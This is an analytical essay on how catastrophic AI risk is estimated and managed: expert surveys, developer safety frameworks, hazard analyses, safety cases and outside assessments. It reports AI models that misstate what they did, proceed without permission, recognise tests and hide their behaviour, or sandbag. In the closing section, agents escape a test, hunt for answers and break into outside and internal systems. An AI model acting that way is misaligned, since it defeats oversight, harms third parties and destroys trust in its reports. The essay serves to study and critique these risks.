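Nine in ten people invited in 2024 did not respond, so the sample could be skewed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey leaned towards an alarmist view. Grace replies that researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, 5%, and such people are unlikely to have joined out of worry. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few sceptics can have quit at the extinction questions.

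This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence about the people who never opened the survey, and the response rate has fallen since the year she checked. Selection can have a large effect. People who chose to attend a public event about AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same question, and their median was in the 40–60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

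A more serious problem is that the answers are inconsistent. In 2023 the median probability of a catastrophe caused by loss of control was 10%, while the median for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way was 5%. The first is one kind of the second, so it can't be more likely. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

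Grace accepts that experts' predictions are unreliable and change with the wording of the question. She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction rather than to people surviving without power over their future. News reports that call the result a "risk of extinction" therefore overstate what respondents said.

Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can take existential risk seriously and still be more concerned about something else.

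### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares forecasts by specialists with those of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events months or a few years ahead. In its 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, a figure still cited in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

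It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The specialists know more about AI, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to specialise in its dangers. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that had answers within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Waiting won't settle the matter either. If humanity survives to 2100, the specialists will have given that outcome a probability of 97% and the superforecasters 99.6%:

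0.996 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Almost eighty more years of survival would thus favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

The form of the question may affect estimates more than the choice of experts does. Grace describes an experiment, which the institute reported in 2023, where people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than estimates given in the usual way. Grace answers that, to her knowledge, this has happened only once, and that a person who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. She is probably right about rounding, but if examples and a different answer format can change estimates this much, many people may have no settled estimate for a survey to measure.

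The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives its results from May and June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are their median estimates:

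| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get an overall probability from the table, a reader has to decide how likely each world is. Someone who gives rapid progress a one in four chance, and treats every other case as slow, gets this for 2100:

(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%

With a three in four chance of rapid progress, the result is 8%. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, so people may disagree about the probability of catastrophe partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

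The superforecasters on this panel take AI's dangers in general seriously. They gave a 70% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts said 62% and the general public 35%.

Other experts have given high figures for events that are far milder than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds, and between rounds the experts could see one another's anonymous reasoning. IDM reports that they judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, but it could also mean losses above $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe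 would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

If the experts had the same few disasters in mind under all 18 headings, the chance of a catastrophe could be little more than 10%. We can infer little about human survival from either figure, because a big enough cyberattack would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

### Figures from people in the field

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* also reports that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low.

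The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) misstates the period covered by the estimate as "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. The article itself gives the correct period.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two much higher estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several from well-known people in the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, gave his latest estimate to the BBC, as reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

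| Person | Event | Time span | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Financial Express |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None given | About 50% | Klainerman |
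| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | Reportedly 70% | Klainerman |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A "catastrophic outcome" | None given | 10% to 25% | Axios |

Axios also reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

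The same percentage can describe very different risks. If the danger were constant over time, a 10% chance within ten years would be about 1% a year, while the expert panel's 10% by 2100, for a world of rapid progress, would be about 0.14% a year. The panel's estimate is also for an event that could leave almost nine in ten people alive. Williams's figure is for a world in which governments and companies do nothing to slow down, so he could consistently expect a much lower risk if they act.

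People inside the companies have seen unreleased models and internal test results, which makes their alarm somewhat more credible. But only a few of them have spoken publicly, and someone who chose a career in preventing AI disasters was probably worried to begin with. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

People who give the estimate of 10% may not have reached it independently. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got answers of about 10%. He thinks the answers probably echoed the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. Experts also read those polls, which may influence their own estimates.

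### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Physicists calculated the danger of the first nuclear test before running it, and Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do the same before they build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He estimates the Compton constant, the chance of losing control of such an AI, at about 90%, based on a mathematical model of how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones.

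The Compton constant is less similar to the atomic bomb case than its name suggests. Arthur Compton's reported limit on acceptable risk was three in a million, whereas Tegmark's 90% is an estimate of the risk itself. The ignition calculations also used tested laws about energy and radiation, but no tested law relates an AI's ability to the chance that people lose control of it.

The formula for argument error, used earlier for the collider reviews, shows how much depends on trusting the model. Suppose someone thinks the model has a 20% chance of being right and would otherwise put the risk at 5%. The overall probability is then:

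(0.20 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.22

If the same person gives the model only a 2% chance of being right, the result is about 7%. The calculation replaces a guess about the risk with a guess about whether the model is right, and the result depends just as much on that guess.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They say there is no set of similar past cases, like the house records an insurer uses to estimate the chance of a fire. They also see no theory from which to derive the probability, as astronomers derive an asteroid's path from the theory of orbits. Finally, they say no record shows who is good at guessing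 the probability, whereas anyone can check thousands of a weather forecaster's earlier forecasts, even if those relied partly on judgement.

They accept that evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, but argue that governments can't respond to every imaginable danger and don't worry much about an alien invasion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI and nobody is working to bring about an alien invasion. But their criticism of the probability estimates doesn't depend on the comparison, and it is largely right. The reactor and rocket estimates were often badly wrong even though engineers could test parts and had data on earlier machines.

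In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agrees that there is little empirical evidence, but says that expert guesses may still be the best evidence available. He wants analysts to express uncertainty in ways that don't require a probability. For example, an expert who can't choose between 1% and 25% could report that range. Averaging the ends to get 13% would suggest that the expert knows more than they do.

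Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, makes a different objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. That standard rules out any confident estimate, whether 0.1% or 50%, but people can test some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a much smarter AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that this would work, because every stage of the laboratory work has to go right, in the right order. Biologists can investigate how hard those stages are, and laboratories can make them harder, even if nobody agrees on the overall probability of a catastrophe.

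In November 2026 two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, which has long opposed environmental predictions of doom, also called for attention to the particular ways AI could cause a catastrophe. They claim no expertise in AI and accept that it brings real risks, including nuclear or biological attacks, but say that the debate has spent too much effort on far-fetched routes to extinction. As an example, they cite a 2025 RAND Corporation study that set aside nuclear war as a cause of extinction because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone. A war that killed a billion people would not count as extinction, so extinction is a poor standard for judging whether AI is safe.

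This is a fair criticism of any survey that asks only about extinction, but less so of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose definition would include such a war if AI caused it. Their objection to the term "misalignment" is weaker. They call it incoherent because critics apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks its instructions by hacking a website. But both models act against someone's intentions, the developer's in the first case and the user's in the second. People who use the term need to specify whose intentions they mean, but it can still describe a real problem when they don't.

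### Whether unreliable numbers favour going ahead or stopping

Grace replies to critics of her surveys that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that lets companies build a technology quickly is betting that the danger is small compared with the benefits, even if no official writes down a probability. Similarly, for someone who cares only about the average cost, refusing to pay $100 to insure against a $10,000 loss makes sense only if the chance of the loss is below 1%.

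The reply is valid but limited. The refusal shows only that the person thinks, or acts as if, the chance is below 1%. It doesn't establish whether the chance is 0.5% or one in a million, and it doesn't make a survey's median more accurate. People can also decide by rules that don't use probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels. They oppose restrictions on AI development that are based on estimates of extinction risk, and argue that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay at AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of their newsletter, points out that if nobody can forecast the risk from AI, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase that risk. He adds that this doesn't show that restricting AI is right.

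Doubt about a low estimate can raise it. Suppose someone's best guess is 1%, but they think it is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, so taking the doubt into account raises the estimate. An estimate of 90% has far more room for error below than above, so doubt should usually lower it.

A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know how much the restriction would change the risk, and none of these surveys measures that. Low forecasts may depend on governments acting. In their written explanations, some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so it would be a mistake to cite their low estimates as a reason not to make those rules. The panel came closer to measuring the effect of a restriction when it estimated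 the risk by 2100 in two scenarios, at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. But those figures don't show that a law to slow AI down would remove eight percentage points of risk. The law might fail, or it might slow the more careful companies and let others overtake them.

AI researchers disagree about what their estimates imply. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. According to a comment published with his article, 2% and 17% call for much the same policy because either would be far too high. But Portfolio reports that 34% of researchers in the same survey said a faster pace of development would make them most optimistic, while 34% chose a slower pace and 29% the current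 one.

Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, supported by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Most respondents judged the risk of an AI catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI. Their answers depend on how much they value that leadership as well as on how dangerous they think AI is.

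## Hazard analyses of frontier AI so far

In 2023, AI developers began to publish the procedures they follow to decide whether to release a particular model, a decision that surveys about extinction don't help with. These procedures start from what a model can do, whereas a hazard analysis starts from the harm that people want to prevent.

### What developers do before a release

A developer picks a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds for each. It tests new models against the thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that three early policies all set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were inadequate. The policies also called for tests that draw out everything a model can do, usually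 before release, during training and after release.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three groups of tracked abilities: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up routes that didn't exist before, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI first used the Critical level in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* concluded that the GPT-6 Astra model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

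The developer usually publishes the test results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they present arguments about how dangerous a model is once its safeguards are in place. Carlucci and colleagues cite one example, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its developer's work.

The people who judge the results mostly work for the developer or sit on its board. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, and Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

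### What the procedures leave out

These procedures cover part of a hazard analysis. The thresholds identify some ways harm could occur, and the safeguards are meant to prevent it. But the hazard depends on what a model can access as well as on its abilities. A model skilled at hacking may be safe on a sealed computer, while a weaker model could do serious damage if an engineer gives it the wrong password.

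OpenAI's criteria also narrow the search for hazards. The company tracks an ability only if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A hazard can be real before anyone knows how to measure it, although it makes sense to require a measurement before setting a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI placed several abilities in a separate research category because they didn't yet meet the criteria. These abilities included undermining safeguards and "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. The criteria also exclude harm that builds up slowly and that people could still remedy.

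Hazard analyses cover internal use of models less consistently than public releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European rules, applies to models that OpenAI has released. It applies only "in some cases" to models in internal use, where it addresses the risk that the models get around human oversight.

Carlucci and colleagues looked for further gaps by using safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws to piece together how a typical frontier company says it controls its AI. They checked whether each safety task had someone to carry it out. The companies described their technical barriers and monitoring in some detail, but four tasks had no one clearly responsible for them: keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents also named someone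 who could expand a model's use before its audit, but no one who could cut it back.

The companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly, but outsiders can't tell. Two of the gaps concern catastrophic risk assessments and regular summaries of them, which California law now requires.

### An STPA of safeguards built for a weaker model

Carlucci and colleagues also applied STPA to a company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They found eight hazards, including at least one that testing the model alone would miss.

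The analysts first listed six losses that a company would find unacceptable, including the loss of human control over its own code and computer systems. They then asked what state of the company could lead to that loss of control. One answer was that its safeguards "do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". For example, if the company replaced its coding agent with a much stronger one over a weekend but kept the monitoring software it had tuned to the old one, the hazard would exist on Monday morning even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

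The first constraint restates the hazard as a requirement that the safeguards always match or exceed the model's real abilities. If the company breaks this constraint, a second one requires it to notice the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing safeguards can handle.

Next, the analysts diagrammed the controllers. A safety and security team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. Among other commands, the safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent.

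That command could be unsafe in several ways. The team might fail to shut the agent down, or might shut it down in the middle of a critical repair. Carlucci and colleagues examined a third case, in which the team shuts the agent down too late, after it has done something harmful.

Finally, they asked what could cause the delay. The warning might be stuck in a queue, so the team doesn't see it in time. Or the team might see the warning and know what to do, but company procedure requires approvals that take too long.

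Some invented figures show how an upgrade can make an adequate procedure fail. The shutdown works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time the agent needs to do serious harm

Suppose a warning takes 30 minutes to reach a person, approval takes 20 and the shutdown takes one, 51 minutes in total. If the old agent needs two hours to do serious harm, the team has more than an hour to spare. If the new agent can do the same harm in 30 minutes, the team will be 21 minutes late, even though every person and program has worked as designed. The company could speed up the warnings, let the person on duty act without approval, or limit what the new agent can do until the safety team has tested its response.

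Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how a good set of controls could deteriorate through ordinary work. Engineers ask for exceptions to the rules, and the exceptions accumulate. The safety team removes alerts that have never caught anything. Agents produce more code, but reviewers get no extra time to read it. Each decision may be sensible, but the same pressure for productivity weakens all the controls together.

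The agent can also influence the standards people use to judge it. If it writes much of the company's code, tests and documentation, those become the reference for what normal code looks like. Any bias in its work could then end up in the tests meant to catch that bias.

These are candidate hazards, and Carlucci and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that any of them occur. They worked from public descriptions, and other analysts would probably draw up a somewhat different list. FRAM also assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards because a ranking without operating data would look more precise than it was. A developer has that data and could use it to complete the analysis.

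### What a systematic method adds

Mylius argues that analysts can use STPA to find causes of harm that workshops and expert discussions may miss. The method also leaves a record linking each loss to the commands that could lead to it, so a reviewer can see what the analysts considered and look for gaps. Developers could use STPA to check whether capability thresholds and model tests cover the important hazards, and Mylius doesn't propose replacing either.

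The analysis may take only modest effort. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and according to Google, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also suggests that language models could do more of the work because the method is structured. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate candidate scenarios, but warned that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

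The Google result is encouraging, but an important defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an incident. Mylius supports his claim with one worked AI scenario. A better test would give several teams the same AI system, with some using STPA and others holding their usual workshops, and compare the hazards each team lists with the incidents that follow. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that STPA produces useful questions about AI is stronger than the evidence that it finds most of the hazards.

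Mylius also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence. To do so, they would need very strong security and a way to deal with models that secretly work against them. Mylius replies that STPA would still be worth doing, because a company that deploys a model without such a safety case should know what risks it is taking.

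### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, after some of its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, OpenAI moved closer to the practice of older industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for attempts that score well.

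OpenAI said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". More capable models may behave in ways that nobody designed and that earlier models didn't show.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says such behaviour is hard to predict because developers largely grow AI systems instead of designing them, Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. Researchers can identify some of the mechanisms inside a model but can't explain how the whole thing works, much as neuroscientists can study parts of the brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. An aircraft engineer can argue from a wing's design and materials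 that it is strong enough, and then test it. Someone writing an AI safety case has no comparable design to argue from, and must rely more on tests and on barriers around the model.

OpenAI's guidelines include several checks on the people who write the safety case. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

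This would be a big improvement on the procedure before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's engineers objected but had no veto. The guidelines also deal with one of the delays in the STPA example, because a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

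The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case covers deployment "in a given context", so a safety case for training doesn't automatically apply to those uses. A model that is safe in a sealed environment may be unsafe on an employee's computer.

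In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider system. A model has to pass one safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to reach the public. OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet during training. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, so that it can find weaknesses first. It monitors all internal use of models with tools. If one layer of protection fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

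Several layers are better than one, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. The gradual weakening that Carlucci and colleagues describe could affect all of them, so a convincing safety case would have to show that the layers are independent and that OpenAI rechecks them whenever it changes the model.

### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

AI safety cases rely heavily on tests, so it matters how much a good result can establish. Tests can reveal danger, as they did in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, even when that might be unsafe.

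A passing result is harder to interpret, partly because the model will face so many situations once deployed. If a developer runs 3,000 realistic tests and the model never does anything dangerous, the true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be about 1 in 1,000, by the 3/n rule used earlier for accident-free periods. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day would behave dangerously about 1,000 times a day. Some of those tasks may also be unlike anything the developer tested.

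A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains the danger by distinguishing evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. Similarly, a developer can learn something important from seeing a model deceive people in a staged situation. If the developer then trains the model until it passes, the training might make it honest or teach it to spot such tests and hide its behaviour, and the test results would look the same either way.

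The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the essay, is a long-standing critic of the race to build superintelligence, but OpenAI takes this problem seriously too. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are in a test, and setting limits above which work can't proceed. It also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the software that grades the model in training. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the people monitoring it would lose a useful source of warning. These measures should reduce the problem, but OpenAI still has to detect whether a model has recognised a test, and a model that conceals its reasoning well could conceal that too.

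Even measuring ability is becoming harder. OpenAI later suggested basing shared industry thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without its perplexity changing, which is why OpenAI wants other tests as well. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because the company calculated them from its internal code.

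### Four outside assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that outside reports would give people "a clearer view" of how AI companies manage risk. The table summarises the terms, taken mainly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

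| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a second, broader study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models that OpenAI keeps internal |
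| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's agreement gives it some protection against censorship. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

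Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

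Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism, and notes that OpenAI described METR's study as less extensive than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) It also reports that the outsiders who investigated the July attack spent only six days on site, and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Several months on a narrow question may therefore produce better evidence than a brief look at everything.

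Rival companies have shown that broader access is possible. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It excluded a few subjects, such as the design of its models, because it feared leaks. OpenAI has the same fear. It recently fired three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information in contacts with an outside researcher, which they dispute. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he asked colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more.

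The criticism is largely right, and the STPA example shows why the missing access matters. An assessor can learn a lot about a model from training records and experiments, but has to see how people work to find out whether the safety team can shut down an agent quickly or whether exceptions to the rules are accumulating. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The agreements should still produce useful evidence about the models, including evidence that OpenAI might not have looked for or published on its own.

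### Would another industry accept this?

The engineer who wrote for MIRI thinks a refinery run in this way would already have shut down. The engineer says a well-run American oil company routinely accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but the astronauts know the danger and agree to it. Using the 5% to 10% range from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the engineer concludes that a mature industry would halt work at once until experts could show that the risk was far lower.

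The essay acknowledges some problems with the comparison. The survey figure covers the whole field over an unspecified period, whereas a refinery assesses one source of risk over one year, and the comparison ignores the benefits of AI. The survey answers are also unreliable, for the reasons given earlier. Still, a figure of 5% would have to be 500 times too high for the true risk to match the refinery's limit of 1 in 10,000, which is for a single death.

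The engineer's complaint about residual risk is stronger because it doesn't depend on the survey. In older industries, a company that proposes a dangerous operation estimates the risk without safeguards, lists the safeguards and estimates how much risk remains. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the remaining risk. Yet OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it is hard to know whether safeguards are sufficient without some idea of how much risk they leave.

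Carlucci and colleagues found no sound way to calculate the probability of losing control, so a developer could fairly say that any number would be made up. Developers should still explain how they reach their decisions. They could publish a range and its basis, or say in advance which observations would convince them that the safeguards were inadequate. If they can do neither, they have no good grounds for telling the public that the remaining risk is acceptable.

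In response to the broader charge, OpenAI says it already slows down when safety requires it. It has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it says it lost ground as a result to competitors whose standards it couldn't verify. Pachocki argues that AI development should go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows, and that voluntary frameworks may have to become mandatory standards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has since proposed that every developer should prove its safeguards are adequate before its models cross an agreed threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

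Those pauses are evidence against the claim that AI companies will release anything they can build, but weaker evidence that the companies can recognise every model they should hold back. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that OpenAI already knew how to run, and withholding a model that annoys or misleads its users is also good business. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of events.

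### How present practice scores on the five tests

OpenAI does best on whether the result could stop deployment, because a result did stop deployment in 2026. The September guidelines also spread the power to stop a training run among several people. But DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the July attack, two employees had warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says that it takes security concerns seriously and has since slowed some of its development.

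OpenAI has also partly met the requirement to reopen the analysis when new evidence appears. It restructured its training systems after the July attack, and its guidelines require a pause if a discovery undermines a safety case. Nobody outside the company has yet seen whether it will follow that rule when an important launch is at stake.

Hazard analyses of frontier AI started with little independence but are becoming more independent. Outsiders now examine some of the models, but OpenAI sets the scope, approves many of the conversations and makes the final decision. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to an independent inspection, although it has exceptions.

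The search for hazards is still not systematic enough. OpenAI has mature tests for a short list of dangerous abilities and has added safety reviews at each stage, but it hasn't published an analysis that starts with the possible losses and examines the people, software and procedures meant to prevent them. Carlucci and colleagues did part of such an analysis using public documents, so a company with full access to its own records could do much better.

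Present practice does not produce grounded probabilities. Developers have measured what their models can do and how often they misbehave in tests, but have no tested way to turn these measurements into a probability of catastrophe. This is mostly due to the limits of current knowledge, not carelessness. A developer who calls the remaining risk acceptable is therefore relying on judgement, as NASA's managers did when they preferred it to statistics.

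## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about the analysis behind them

OpenAI's judgement about its own safeguards proved wrong in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from one of its tests and attacked another company. Over the next few months several developers disclosed incidents in which their models had broken into outside systems or reached the internet without permission. The remedy in each case depends on whether the developer's analysis missed the hazard or identified it and trusted a weak safeguard.

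### The incidents, from April to September

The July tests measured the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never planned to release. On 8 July, agents reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep closed. Some of them looked for the test answers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, between 10 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

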